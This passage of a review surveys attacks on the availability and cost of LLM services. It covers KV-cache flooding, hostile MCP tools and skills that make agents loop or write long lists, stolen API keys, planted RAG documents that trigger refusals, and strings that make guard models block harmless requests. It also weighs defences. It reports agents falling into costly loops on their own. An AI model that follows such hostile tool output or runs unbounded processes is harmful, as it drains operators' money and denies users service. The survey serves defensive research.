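where the 2 stands for one key and one value. A model with 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, using two bytes per number, needs 131,072 bytes per token. An answer of 8,000 tokens therefore takes up about a gigabyte, which normally stays occupied until the answer ends.

Servers process many requests together because graphics cards process single requests inefficiently. In older systems, a batch of requests had to finish before the next could start, so one very long answer held up everyone in the queue. Continuous batching lets the server change the batch after every token. When a short answer ends, a waiting request takes its place while the long answer continues.

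*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a hostile request delays other requests when memory is plentiful. The delay is roughly the time needed to process the hostile request's input divided by the number of places in the batch, regardless of how long the answer is. With 16 places and 100 milliseconds of processing, the delay is about 6 milliseconds.

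To test whether hostile requests slow other users, Wang and colleagues used LoopLLM to attack Qwen3-8B, an open model. They ran the model on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card using vLLM, a popular open-source serving system, with sixteen requests running at a time. Even when 50 to 75% of the requests were hostile, normal users' latency rose by only 3 to 5.7%, and their time to first token barely changed. They also describe total latency as rising from 7 to 8 seconds, which would be about 14%, so those two numbers are presumably rounded.

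The small delay came from slower generation. At each step, the graphics card reads the stored keys and values of every running request, and long answers increase the amount it has to read. Normal users' tokens therefore arrived slightly further apart, although their requests did not queue.

Miao and colleagues got a different result on their own vLLM server. They report that when only 10% of requests were hostile, time to first token doubled or tripled, and generation slowed from about 80 tokens per second to less than 60. In a related test, time to first token rose from 22.4 to 40.1 milliseconds, a large relative increase but too short a delay for anyone to notice.

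The two teams also loaded their servers differently. Wang and colleagues kept 16 requests running regardless of how many were hostile, so each hostile request replaced an ordinary one. Miao and colleagues sent 20 requests a minute, so long answers piled up on top of the normal load, and the average number of requests running at once rose from 2.2 to 17.4. At that arrival rate, this implies that the average request stayed on the server for about 52 seconds instead of 7. Public services are closer to Miao and colleagues' setup, since new requests keep arriving while the long answers run. Even in that setup, the hostile requests brought cache use to only 17% of capacity.

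### What happens when the memory is full

Continuous batching protects other users only while there is memory for their requests. Wang and colleagues therefore designed an attack, Fill and Squeeze, that fills the cache with long answers and then keeps it nearly full.

A full cache causes head-of-line blocking. vLLM admits requests in order of arrival, so if the request at the front of the queue needs more memory than is free, the server admits nothing else, even if shorter requests further back would fit.

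Meanwhile, the answers in progress keep growing. When they no longer fit in the cache, vLLM evicts the request it admitted most recently and puts it back at the front of the queue. Older versions copied the request's cached data to main memory, but newer ones discard it. To resume, the server must reprocess the original request and everything it had already written. Attention computation grows with the square of the length, so long answers take disproportionately more computation to recover, although common optimisations reduce the actual delay. When the cache is nearly full, the attacker needs only a few extra tokens to trigger an eviction.

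The main experiment compared Fill and Squeeze with three older attacks, which sent their requests at fixed intervals. One of these, ExtendAttack, makes a reasoning model decode disguised text piece by piece. Fill and Squeeze ran once with plain requests for long text and once with ExtendAttack's prompts.

| Average time to first token for normal users, in seconds | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
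|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain requests | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

Wang and colleagues give two ranges for the slowdown. The larger, 75 to 742 times, compares the plain-request version of Fill and Squeeze with no attack, on Qwen3 and Gemma3. The other, 20 to 280 times, is meant as a comparison with earlier attacks, but the table doesn't support it as a general claim. Against the strongest earlier attack on each model, the better version of Fill and Squeeze was about 20 times as effective on Qwen3, 10 times on Gemma3 and only 1.2 times on the DeepSeek model. The plain-request version did worse than ExtendAttack on the DeepSeek model.

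The averages also don't show how unevenly the delay was spread across requests. On Qwen3, plain Fill and Squeeze produced an average wait of 11 seconds, but the longest 1% of waits were at least 400 seconds. On Gemma3, the average was 98 seconds and the longest 1% were at least 168 seconds, which means long waits were much more common than on Qwen3.

These results contradict the claim that older attacks are harmless to other users. LoopLLM, which barely affected anyone in the batching test, made users of the same model wait twelve times as long in this one. Memory probably explains the difference. In another of Wang and colleagues' measurements, 16 simultaneous requests filled at most about 9% of the cache, so the batching test probably never came close to the limit. In the main experiment, LoopLLM caused 1,104 evictions on Qwen3, while Engorgio caused none, even after 4,613 requests. Engorgio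 did not raise the time to first token, but it increased the gap between normal users' tokens from 35 to about 48 milliseconds.

Older attacks did even better on SGLang, another open-source serving system. Before admitting a request, SGLang reserves memory for the expected answer, up to 4,096 tokens. This precaution made flooding easier, because the server can run out of memory to reserve while some of it is still unused. On Gemma3, LoopLLM raised the average wait to 267 seconds, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze.

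The experiment favoured the attacker by assuming that inputs were not filtered, that one user could occupy any amount of memory, and that the attacker could open several accounts. The main results come from small models on a single card. Wang and colleagues gave the model and its cache 90% of the card's 48 gigabytes. An eight-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which leaves room for roughly 26 answers of 8,000 tokens at the rate calculated above. When they spread a model across eight cards, an attack of the same strength no longer worked. A stronger attack might work, but it would cost more and be easier to notice.

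The experiments did not target a public service, so the results can't show how a commercial provider's system would respond. The attack was cheap where it worked. At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4o mini, each Fill and Squeeze attack on vLLM in the table cost between $0.42 and $0.95.

### Defences and honest users with long tasks

An output cap limits how much memory one answer can occupy. Fill and Squeeze failed against Llama-3.1-8B, which Wang and colleagues say could hold only 8,192 tokens and tended to end its answers early. The average time to first token was 127 milliseconds under attack and 144 without it. In Miao and colleagues' tests, a cap reduced the number of running requests from 17.4 to 6.2, still almost three times the normal number. A cap also restricts customers who want long documents, and providers have been extending their models' limits for such uses.

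Caps also make request limits more useful. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, an attacker would need about 200 simultaneous answers, instead of 26, to fill the card in the example above. Without a cap, request limits in Miao and colleagues' test reduced the number of requests running only from 17.4 to 16.4. Two hostile requests a minute were enough to cause the backlog, and few services would set a limit that low. Blocking the attacker's IP address worked better, leaving 7.4 requests running, until the attacker began changing addresses.

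Fill and Squeeze depends on a shared cache in which any user can take all the free space, so an operator could give each user a memory quota. But if 50 users shared a cache of 200,000 tokens equally, each would have only 4,000, which is too little to summarise a long report. Most of the memory would also sit idle when few users were active. The operator could lend out unused space and reclaim it when others need it, but reclaiming it means evicting someone's half-finished answer. The operator would also have to make it hard to open many accounts, since each account would have its own quota.

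Changing the order of the queue would address head-of-line blocking, in which one oversized request holds up everyone behind it. Wang and colleagues suggest letting the server skip a request that doesn't fit and admit a smaller one behind it. Fair queuing, which shares admission among users instead of following the order of arrival, would have a similar effect. But an attacker could send many small requests to take up the space, and an honest user with a long document might wait indefinitely while smaller requests are admitted first. Neither method stops long answers that are already running from slowing generation.

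Evicting the request that uses the most memory, rather than the newest one, would be more likely to remove the attacker's requests. It would also interrupt a lawyer halfway through a long contract, and such requests take the most computation to recover. Wang and colleagues did not test these changes to the scheduler. They prefer to look for accounts that repeatedly get maximum-length answers from short requests and slow those accounts down, although a novelist who asks for chapters in one-line prompts would show much the same pattern.

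Miao and colleagues tested monitoring the output. Detecting loops reduced the number of running requests to 9.1, and monitoring for excessive reasoning reduced it to 6.2. They also tried three published methods for shortening answers. The most effective cut Chatter's answers on GSM8K from 13,346 to 5,088 tokens, still 12 times the normal length.

Filters can instead try to detect hostile prompts before the model runs. The simplest filters look for improbable strings of words. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) measured filters by F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a filter catches most hostile prompts and most of the prompts it flags are hostile. A filter for improbable text scored 96 or more on three attacks that use at least some gibberish, but only 37 on AutoDoS, which writes fluent requests.

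SHIELD, their own system, compares a prompt with known attacks, searches it for known hostile fragments, and asks a second language model to judge it. It scored between 95 and 100 on all four attacks. None of the four used unsolvable maths problems like those of Wang, Cao and colleagues. A filter would struggle to tell such problems from a homework question that a student copied incompletely. SHIELD also does not address models that someone has trained to write long answers.

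Sivaroopan and colleagues chose a cautious similarity threshold because a stricter filter would block honest prompts that resemble known attacks. Honest users still wait longest, since their prompts have to pass all three of SHIELD's checks, which takes about 1.8 seconds, while a familiar attack can be rejected after the first, which takes 97 milliseconds. LoopLLM made normal users of Qwen3-8B wait about as long as all three checks take.

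## Running up the bill of an AI agent through its tools

Kelly and colleagues studied pay-as-you-go, or serverless, platforms, where a denial-of-wallet attacker has to keep sending requests and the bill grows in proportion to their number. An AI agent calls its model many times to complete one task, and each call costs money. If the agent consults a hostile tool, one request from an honest user can therefore be enough to run up the bill.

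Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets programs called MCP servers offer a model functions such as document search. Anyone can publish such a server. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to these systems, warns that malicious code in a server package on a public registry runs in every deployment that installs it. It adds that the protocol gives users no way to check whether a tool has changed since they approved it. A tool could therefore work normally during a review and start inflating bills a month later.

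### Why an agent pays for the same result again

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a report. The program that runs the agent, called the host, sends the request to the model, which outputs a search command. The host runs the search and calls the model again. The input to this second call has to include the user's request and the search result, because the model's next step depends on both. If that step is another search, the input to the third call includes the request and two results. The provider bills for the whole input every time, and the bill is about the same whether the host resends the history or the provider stores it.

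Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total. Let the first input have *P* tokens and each tool result *T* tokens, and let the agent call the model *N* times. Call number *n* contains the first input and *n* − 1 results, so the calls together take

*N*·*P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 · *T*

input tokens. This leaves out the model's own messages, which also join the history.

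With *P* = 1,000, *T* = 2,000 and *N* = 20, the first input accounts for 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 tokens and the tool results for 190 × 2,000 = 380,000. The total is 400,000 tokens, or 400 times the input of the first call. The provider bills the first result 19 times. At $2 per million input tokens, the session costs 80 cents. Doubling the calls to 40 raises the total to 1.6 million tokens, four times as many.

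Non-malicious tools cause the same growth, but someone who controls a tool can increase both *T* and *N* by returning long results and encouraging another call. In an example from Zhang, Xia and colleagues, an agent searches for a report on a security breach, and the tool returns 200 partial matches and suggests continuing on page 2. The reply is correctly formatted and on topic. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's account or computer.

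### A factor of 14,293 and a bill of $3.40

Zhang, Xia and colleagues measured such attacks on six model families in 243 sessions, including some benign ones for comparison. A trigger of 2 to 10 tokens started each attack session, and the hostile tool then followed one of six strategies. In the simplest, the tool returned padding and asked the model to call it again. In the others, it changed the format of the padding, spread the loop over several tools, began with small results and enlarged them later, asked the model to write long analyses, or adjusted the size of its results to stay below a suspected limit.

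In the most extreme session, on Mistral-Large, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. Yet among the 69 attack sessions for which the researchers had a price, the most expensive cost only $3.40 at list prices. The average was $0.82, and 51 cost more than 10 cents. The most expensive of the nine benign sessions with a price cost $0.025.

The ratio is large mainly because the first call is small. If the first input in the worked example had 10 tokens instead of 1,000, the session would use 380,200 tokens instead of 400,000 and cost slightly less, but the ratio would rise from 400 to 38,020. Benign sessions on GPT-4o also had high ratios, with a median of 36 and one reaching 209.

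Even the comparison in dollars exaggerates what the hostile tool adds, because attack sessions can also involve more steps. When Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared attacks with benign tasks that also used four tool calls, the attack that relied on retained padding cost 25 to 31% more. An attack that started small and grew later cost no more than the benign tasks with one provider and 12% less with the other. An attacker who wants to do serious damage therefore has to keep the agent running for more steps. On Llama-3.3-70B, all nine sessions with the simplest attack ended within two turns, and their median ratio was slightly below that of benign use.

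The total cost depends on how many sessions use the tool. At an average of $0.82 per session, 100 sessions a day would cost the agents' owners $82 a day in total, and 10,000 would cost $8,200. The attacker can't start those sessions and has to wait for users to choose the tool. A session could cost far more than $3.40 if an agent were left running overnight without the limits on turns and spending that the researchers set in their live experiments.

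Prompt caching reduces the bill. The provider keeps the results it computed for the opening part of an input and charges less when a later call begins with the same text. In the worked example, only 39,000 of the 400,000 tokens are new, and the rest are repeats. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the session costs as much as 75,100 ordinary tokens, a saving of 81%. If they cost half, the saving is 45%. The number of repeated tokens still grows with the square of the number of calls, so a long enough session still becomes expensive.

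Actual savings depend on how often the cache works. In a separate test by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, caching halved the cost on Mistral's service, where 58% of input tokens came from the cache at a tenth of the usual price. On Groq, which charged half price for cached tokens, only 2% came from the cache, and the bill fell by less than 1%.

### Why the published factors differ

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, report a factor of 658 for an attack that makes the model write more instead of read more. Their hostile server requires the agent to include a long list of numbers, in full, with each tool call. If the agent abbreviates the list, the server requests it again; once the list is complete, the server reports progress and requests the next one. After the last list, it returns the correct result, so the user sees nothing wrong with the answer. A limit on output per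 call doesn't prevent this, because the limit resets with every call.

The tests covered six models and 464 queries in a simulator. The factor of 658 comes from Mistral-Large on one of two sets of tasks, where it wrote 57,255 tokens per query instead of its normal 87. Seed-32B wrote 90,298 tokens on the same tasks, but it normally writes 950, so its factor was only 95. Ranking the models by this factor would make Mistral-Large look the most vulnerable, even though it wrote the fewest tokens of any model under this attack.

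The long lists also affected other users. The share of the graphics cards' key-value cache in use rose from under 1% to between 35 and 74%, and a legitimate workload running alongside ran at about half its previous speed. The server was processing 25 queries at a time during the attack, so these figures don't show the effect of a single hostile session.

In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) tried a similar attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users can extend with "skills", packages of written instructions and scripts. Their malicious skill presents the number lists as a security check that a data provider requires. An early version of the paper, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues quote, reported that the attack used 6 to 7 times as many tokens. The revised version reports 2.7 to 16.4 times as much input as an ordinary request, depending on the model and the length of the lists.

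These factors are much lower partly because OpenClaw can run programs, so the models wrote short scripts to produce the numbers instead of writing them out. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote at most 1,273 tokens, even when the skill required five lists of 2,000 numbers each. The baseline is also much larger than in the other experiments because every call includes OpenClaw's standing instructions and the description of every installed skill. An ordinary request took 13,337 input tokens with Gemini and 60,593 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

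With the longest lists, the cost of a request to Gemini rose from 2 to 29 cents, a factor of 15. For Claude it rose by a factor of only 5.4, but the increase in dollars was three times as large, from 19 cents to $1.01, and Claude failed to return the expected result. These prices ignore caching, and more than 90% of the input in these runs came from the cache, so the real bills were probably much lower.

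Tools can also prolong a task by sending an agent back and forth between them. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, connected tools in a circle and reported up to 142 times as many tokens, according to Zhang, Xia and colleagues. This figure counts total tokens, not just the output that Zhou and colleagues counted or the repeated input in *Persistent Billable State*.

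*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) counts calls instead of tokens. The attacker is a customer of a company that sells an agent by subscription and lets customers add tools. The attacker adds a tool that reports whether a staff directory has finished updating, then asks the agent to create a channel for the team and confirm that the update is complete. If colleagues keep changing the directory, the tool truthfully reports that work is pending, and the agent may keep checking long after it has created the channel. In this example, the number of calls rose from 5 to 200, the experiment's limit. The company pays for every call, while the customer's subscription fee stays the same.

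The largest increase in *OverServe* was 93.88-fold. This shows what the attack can do on a suitable task, not its average effect, because Yu and colleagues selected the tasks and searched for combinations of tool and prompt that produced many calls. The attack is still hard to detect because the tool is accurate, the request is reasonable, and in their example only the two together caused the repeated checking.

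| Study | What it counts | What it divides by | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xia and colleagues | Input over the whole session | Input of that session's first call | 14,293 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output per query | Output with an honest tool | 658 |
| Yu and colleagues | Requests made by the agent | Requests in a normal run | 94 |
| Dong and Lu | Input over the whole session | Input of an ordinary request | 16.4 |

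One session can produce several of these ratios. Suppose an honest version of the tool in the worked example returns 200 tokens at a time instead of 2,000. The honest session then takes 58,000 input tokens, and the hostile one takes 400,000. The hostile session uses 6.9 times as many input tokens as the honest one and 400 times as many as its own first call. If the model writes no more than usual, the ratio for output tokens is 1. Extra dollars per task is a better measure for an operator who wants to compare attacks.

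### Deleting or compressing the history

If repeated tool results cause the growth, the host could delete old ones. Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared three policies on 12 tasks with models from two providers. The host either kept every result, replaced each one except the latest with a short note about where it came from, or replaced the older ones with a summary of their facts. An ordinary program wrote the summaries, so they required no extra model calls.

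In one version of the tasks, the tool repeated the facts gathered so far and added useless text. Keeping the full history cost 21 to 36% more than using deletion or compression. In the other version, each result contained a record that the agent needed later. With deletion, the agent completed only 2 of 12 tasks with each provider. With compression, it completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other, about as many as with the full history.

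The savings were typically only about a hundredth of a cent per session, because the sessions were short and the models cheap. The tasks also suited compression, since the researchers knew which facts each step would need. An agent looking for the cause of a software crash may not discover until the tenth step that one line of the second log mattered, and a summary might have dropped that line.

### Spending caps and honest work

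A host can also limit the size of each input, its growth from one call to the next, the number of tool calls and the total cost. Zhang, Xia and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks against these limits at three levels of strictness, and the limits stopped every one. Recorded attacks can't adapt when a limit stops them, so the researchers also constructed seven sequences designed to avoid particular limits. None cost more than 10.5 cents, just above the spending limit of 10 cents.

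The growth limit usually stopped the recorded attacks first. At the middle setting, it ended a session if the input grew by more than 10,000 tokens in one step, or by more than 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first input. It wrongly stopped 2 of 1,050 honest sessions. By contrast, a limit of five consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60 honest tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps.

Spending caps cause a similar problem. Zhang, Xia and colleagues also tested two caps on 24 long tasks. A fixed cap of 10 cents interrupted nine unfinished tasks, and the agent completed 13 of the 24. The other cap started at 10 cents but rose to 13 and then 16 cents as the agent reached milestones. The host checked these milestones itself, because a hostile tool could falsely report progress. This cap interrupted no unfinished tasks, and the agent completed 22.

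The comparison favours the progress-based cap, which could release up to 60% more money than the fixed cap. The average session cost 11.3 cents under the progress-based cap and 9.9 under the fixed one, so a fixed cap of 13 or 16 cents, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues did not test, might have done nearly as well. The order of the runs also mattered, since the fixed cap allowed 9 of 12 successes when its run came second and could benefit from caching, but only 4 of 12 when it came first.

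Still, tying the budget to progress limits an attack that makes no progress to 10 cents while letting an honest task spend more as it advances, which a higher fixed cap can't do. But progress is hard to define. The test tasks had ten milestones with known answers, and a host can't check milestones in the same way when a user asks an agent to research a subject where the answers aren't yet known.

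Zhou and colleagues warn that caps on tokens and tool calls limit the cost of their attack but don't reliably stop it. The agent uses most of its allowance and then often returns a correct answer. In the *OverServe* example, the limit of 200 calls was 40 times what the task needed.

Few tool servers seem to have such limits of their own. Zhang, Xia and colleagues scanned the code of 3,830 public MCP repositories and found signs of a safeguard in only 71. The low count is less of a concern because they argue that the host should enforce the limits, and a malicious server would be unlikely to limit itself. The scan covered servers and connection software, so it gives little information about how many hosts have limits.

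### Overruns without an attacker

Agents also overspend by accident. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, chat and files, reports that the agents fell into costly conversational loops. They also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cost overruns from 2023 to 2026 by searching the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. In the most expensive case, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending, over 600 times the cost of the worst attack session in *Persistent Billable State*, even though no attacker was involved. Khan looked for projects and reports that mentioned cost problems, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are. It also omits commercial products whose owners keep fault reports private.

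The most frequent cause was a retry loop, in which an agent repeats a failed action and each attempt adds to the bill. Retry loops account for 27 of the 110 entries in the wider catalogue, which also includes requests for spending controls and gaps that developers acknowledged. Missing or misleading cost information accounts for another 22. These counts are rough because two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately.

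Eleven entries involve an agent that delegates work to others. Suppose an agent has spent 90 cents of a one-dollar budget and starts five helpers at once. Each helper checks the budget, sees 10 cents left, and makes a 10-cent call before any of the others has recorded its spending. The total comes to $1.40, although no helper spent more than the balance it saw. In Khan's test, a program with this fault exceeded its budget in all 30 runs, while a version that let only one helper at a time check and update the spending counter never did. Khan also wrote a library for the Rust programming language that rejects the faulty version before it can run.

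Because nobody knows the length of an answer in advance, Khan's library reserves a cautious estimate of each call's cost, refuses the call if the budget can't cover that estimate, and releases whatever the call doesn't use. By default the estimate is 4 to 6 times the actual cost, so a call that will cost 5 cents may need 20 to 30 cents of free budget. The library could therefore refuse the last useful step of a task that the budget would have covered. The method is less reliable for reasoning models, because providers also bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit may not cover.

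### Stolen access to models

A spending cap in the host does not stop someone who steals the key that the host uses to log in to the model provider, because the thief can call the model from another computer and the provider will bill the key's owner. This is a case of a compromised insider, although the thief may only want to use an expensive model for free or sell access to it.

The cloud security company Sysdig described such a case in May 2024 and named the practice LLMjacking. Attackers broke into a server that ran a vulnerable version of Laravel, software for building websites, and stole cloud credentials, which they used to look for Claude models in the victim's cloud account. To check whether the account had access, they sent requests with an invalid output limit of minus one token. The resulting error message confirmed access without the model generating any text.

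Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. This is a worst case that assumes the thief uses the account's full quota around the clock. Prices, models and quotas have also changed since 2024. Account owners can calculate their own exposure from their quota and token prices. For example, with a quota of one million output tokens a minute at $15 per million, a thief could spend $15 a minute, or $21,600 a day.

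Only a limit enforced by the provider can stop this spending, because every call passes through the provider. Khan recommends such limits where they exist, and notes that Amazon's Bedrock service can revoke access automatically when spending crosses a threshold. The threshold has to allow for the owner's busiest day of legitimate use, so a careful thief can stay below it for weeks. If the thief crosses it, the owner's own service also loses access to the model.

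## Making a running system refuse or fail to answer

The attacks described so far show up in response times or on the bill. An attacker can also make a system useless while both look normal, by causing it to refuse legitimate users. Operators often check that a service is up by sending test requests and timing the replies. A refusal arrives promptly and takes less computation than a full answer, so a service that refuses its users can pass this check.

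### A spam filter that rejects real mail

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, a popular spam filter, reject legitimate mail. Their attacker could only send email. The victim regularly retrained the filter on all incoming mail and correctly labelled the attacker's messages as spam.

SpamBayes gives each word a score. If a share *s* of spam messages and a share *h* of legitimate messages contain the word, its score is

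*s* / (*s* + *h*),

before an adjustment for words the filter has rarely seen. The filter combines the scores of the most telling words and labels the message legitimate, spam or unsure.

Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a supplier's name appears in five of the legitimate ones and in no spam, so its score is 0. If the attacker then sends 101 messages containing the name, *s* rises to 101/5,101, or about 2%, while *h* stays at 0.1%. The score rises to 0.95, which makes the name strong evidence of spam. The score of a word that already appears in a fifth of legitimate mail would hardly change.

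The attacker doesn't need to know the supplier's name, because a message can contain a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues used messages containing 90,000 words common in online discussion groups. With 101 such messages, 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages were very long, though. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as much text as the original training set.

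A focused attack blocks one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. In a test with only 20 target messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in a target and added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000 changed the target's classification 60% of the time.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new message and discards the message if including it lowers accuracy too much. The defence discarded every dictionary-attack message and no ordinary spam. It couldn't detect the focused attack, because the damage appears only when the target message arrives.

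The idea of poisoning a filter to cause false alarms goes back to at least 2004. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 test in which researchers made a spam filter less precise by adding common English words to the spam it trained on.

### One document that blocks one question

Many chatbots answer from a collection of documents, such as a company's files or a site's reviews. The system finds the documents closest in meaning to the question and passes both the question and the documents to a language model. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

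*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that a single planted document, called a blocker, can stop a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system from answering a chosen question. A business owner might use one to keep bad reviews out of an AI summary, or an employee to hide customer complaints. The attacker can add and edit one document and query the system freely, but doesn't know which models it uses and can't change other documents.

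The blocker begins with the target question, which makes it a close match. The system retrieved it for over 97% of target questions and never for any other question. The rest of the blocker is a string of 50 tokens, which a program adjusts in rounds. In each round, the program picks one position in the string, tries 32 random replacements, asks the system the question with each version in place, and keeps the version whose reply is most similar to a refusal. Each blocker took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 questions, which an alert operator might notice.

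Shafran and colleagues tested six open models on 100 questions from each of two collections. Depending on the set-up, the blockers prevented the system from answering 28 to 73% of the questions it had answered before. The system typically replied that the documents lacked the information or that an answer would be unsafe. Blockers tuned on one model rarely worked on others, and prevented answers to at most 13% of questions on eight larger or commercial models.

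*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TabooRAG, an attack that works on newer models without sending any queries to the target system. A language model writes a document that links the subject of the question to an invented risk, such as a court order against revealing someone's identity. The document contains no instructions and reads like an encyclopedia entry or a legal notice. The attacker refines it on a separate model until that model refuses to answer. The same document often works on the target too, probably because developers train their models to refuse similar things. Documents refined on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, blocked GPT-5.2 from answering 83% of the questions in one collection.

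The table compares TabooRAG with two earlier methods on GPT-5.2, before and after the operator screens new documents for injected instructions.

| Questions blocked, unscreened → screened | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker from *Machine Against the RAG* | 21.5% → 5.0% | 19.5% → 4.6% | 25.2% → 6.5% |
| Safety warning that tells the model to refuse | 25.0% → 0% | 8.5% → 1.3% | 87.7% → 0% |
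| TabooRAG | 76.3% → 73.1% | 68.5% → 67.8% | 94.5% → 76.0% |

On Natural Questions, the system retrieved a TabooRAG document for 82.4% of questions, and GPT-5.2 failed to answer nearly every time it received one. The attack needs a separate document for each targeted question, and a user who asks about something else gets a normal answer.

### False alarms in safety filters

Many services pass each request to a guard model, which labels it safe or unsafe before the main model answers. Most research on guards concerns harmful requests that they miss. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) instead shows how an attacker can make guards block harmless ones. The attacker plants a short string in the victim's prompt template, which is stored text that an application adds to every request. An attacker could do this by, for example, exploiting a software bug or offering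 a doctored template for download. The string then reaches the guard with every request the victim sends.

A program finds the string by starting with an openly harmful request and repeatedly replacing or deleting tokens. It keeps versions that still set off the guard but are shorter and look less suspicious. On Llama Guard 3, an open guard model from Meta, strings of about 30 characters blocked over 97% of harmless requests. This search used the guard's weights. Without access to the weights, the attack blocked 51 to 87% of requests on the same guard, depending on where the string went, but only 12 to 16% on GPT-4o.

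An insider who can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) can make it refuse requests without changing the victim's template. After fine-tuning on ten harmless requests paired with refusals, GPT-3.5 refused 57% of test requests, but GPT-4o refused only 2%. An attacker can also poison the training data so that the model writes gibberish when a trigger appears.

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, caused false alarms by slightly altering ordinary photographs so that a guard's internal representation of each one moved closer to those of a set of unsafe images. An attacker could post such pictures online and wait for people to upload them to an image-editing service. At the larger of two alteration sizes, four open guards flagged 75.6 to 85.9% of the altered pictures from one collection, even with user requests that the attacker had not seen. Compressing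 the pictures barely helped as a defence. But the attacker needs the weights of the exact guard, because pictures made for one guard set off the others less than 4% of the time.

The attacker could also choose which type of violation the guard reported. When Shi and colleagues aimed for violent crime, one guard gave about 80% of the pictures that label. A user might then have their account suspended as well as their upload rejected.

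Shi and colleagues first removed pictures and requests that already caused false alarms, so these results don't measure how often guards block unaltered pictures. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that this filtering is why their error rate on clean images is close to zero.

### Why a stricter filter can be easier to set off

Suppose a guard scores requests from 0 to 1 and blocks anything that scores 0.9 or higher. An attacker who wants it to block a harmless request that scores 0.2 has to raise its score by 0.7. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.5 to catch more harmful requests, the attacker has to raise the score by only 0.3.

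Some evidence fits this argument. When Zhang and colleagues inserted their strings at random positions, the first Llama Guard blocked 53.5% of harmless requests, the second 79.6% and the third 83.5%. Shafran and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b was the easiest of three small models to block, and it also ranked as the most trustworthy of the three on a public benchmark. Neither comparison isolates the effect of strictness, because the models also differ in other ways. GPT-4o's resistance suggests that a capable model can be cautious without being so easy to block.

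Stricter protection can also make a model refuse harmless requests when nobody is attacking. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that one added defence made a Gemma model refuse more than half of the safe prompts in a test set with sensitive wording. Defences against induced false alarms can make guards miss harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues tried two published methods that weakened their attack, but the guards then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones.

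### Integrity or availability

One could object that all of these are attacks on integrity, because the attacker tampers with training data, a document, a template or a picture, and the system then produces a wrong output. If every useless output counted as a loss of availability, the term would cover every kind of error.

The objection is right about how the attacks work, but Nelson and colleagues classify attacks by their effect. They count spam that gets through the filter as an integrity violation and legitimate mail that the filter blocks as an availability violation. The same attack can therefore compromise both the integrity of the training data and the availability of the mail. It seems reasonable to use "availability" when a system withholds an answer, and "integrity" alone when it gives a false one. Otherwise "availability" would cover everything, as the objection says.

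Defenders act differently depending on whether they see an attack as an integrity problem or an availability problem. A defender focused on integrity restricts who can add documents or training data, checks additions, and looks for the corrupted item after an attack, but may not measure how many users are getting answers in the meantime. If the concern is availability, the defender sets a target for the share of legitimate requests that get a usable answer, treats a drop as an outage, and prepares a fallback, such as last month's version of the filter.

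Treating refusals only as an outage is risky, because the quickest way to restore service is to switch the filter off. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes aims for this result, because a victim who stops using the filter sees all the spam. An operator whose guard blocks everyone should therefore go back to an earlier version of the guard or send blocked requests to human reviewers, even if that is slower.

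### Monitoring refusals

Operators first have to count refusals correctly. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2%. An operator who looked only at the model's own replies would have missed almost three-quarters of the refusals.

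Searching replies for stock refusal phrases is also unreliable. In the same work, this method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate across all prompts at 32.8%, against 20.9% when a judge assessed the replies, because the model often begins with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, it gave 7.0% against the judge's 11.5%. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that older models such as GPT-4o tend to refuse in one fixed sentence, while newer ones vary their wording.

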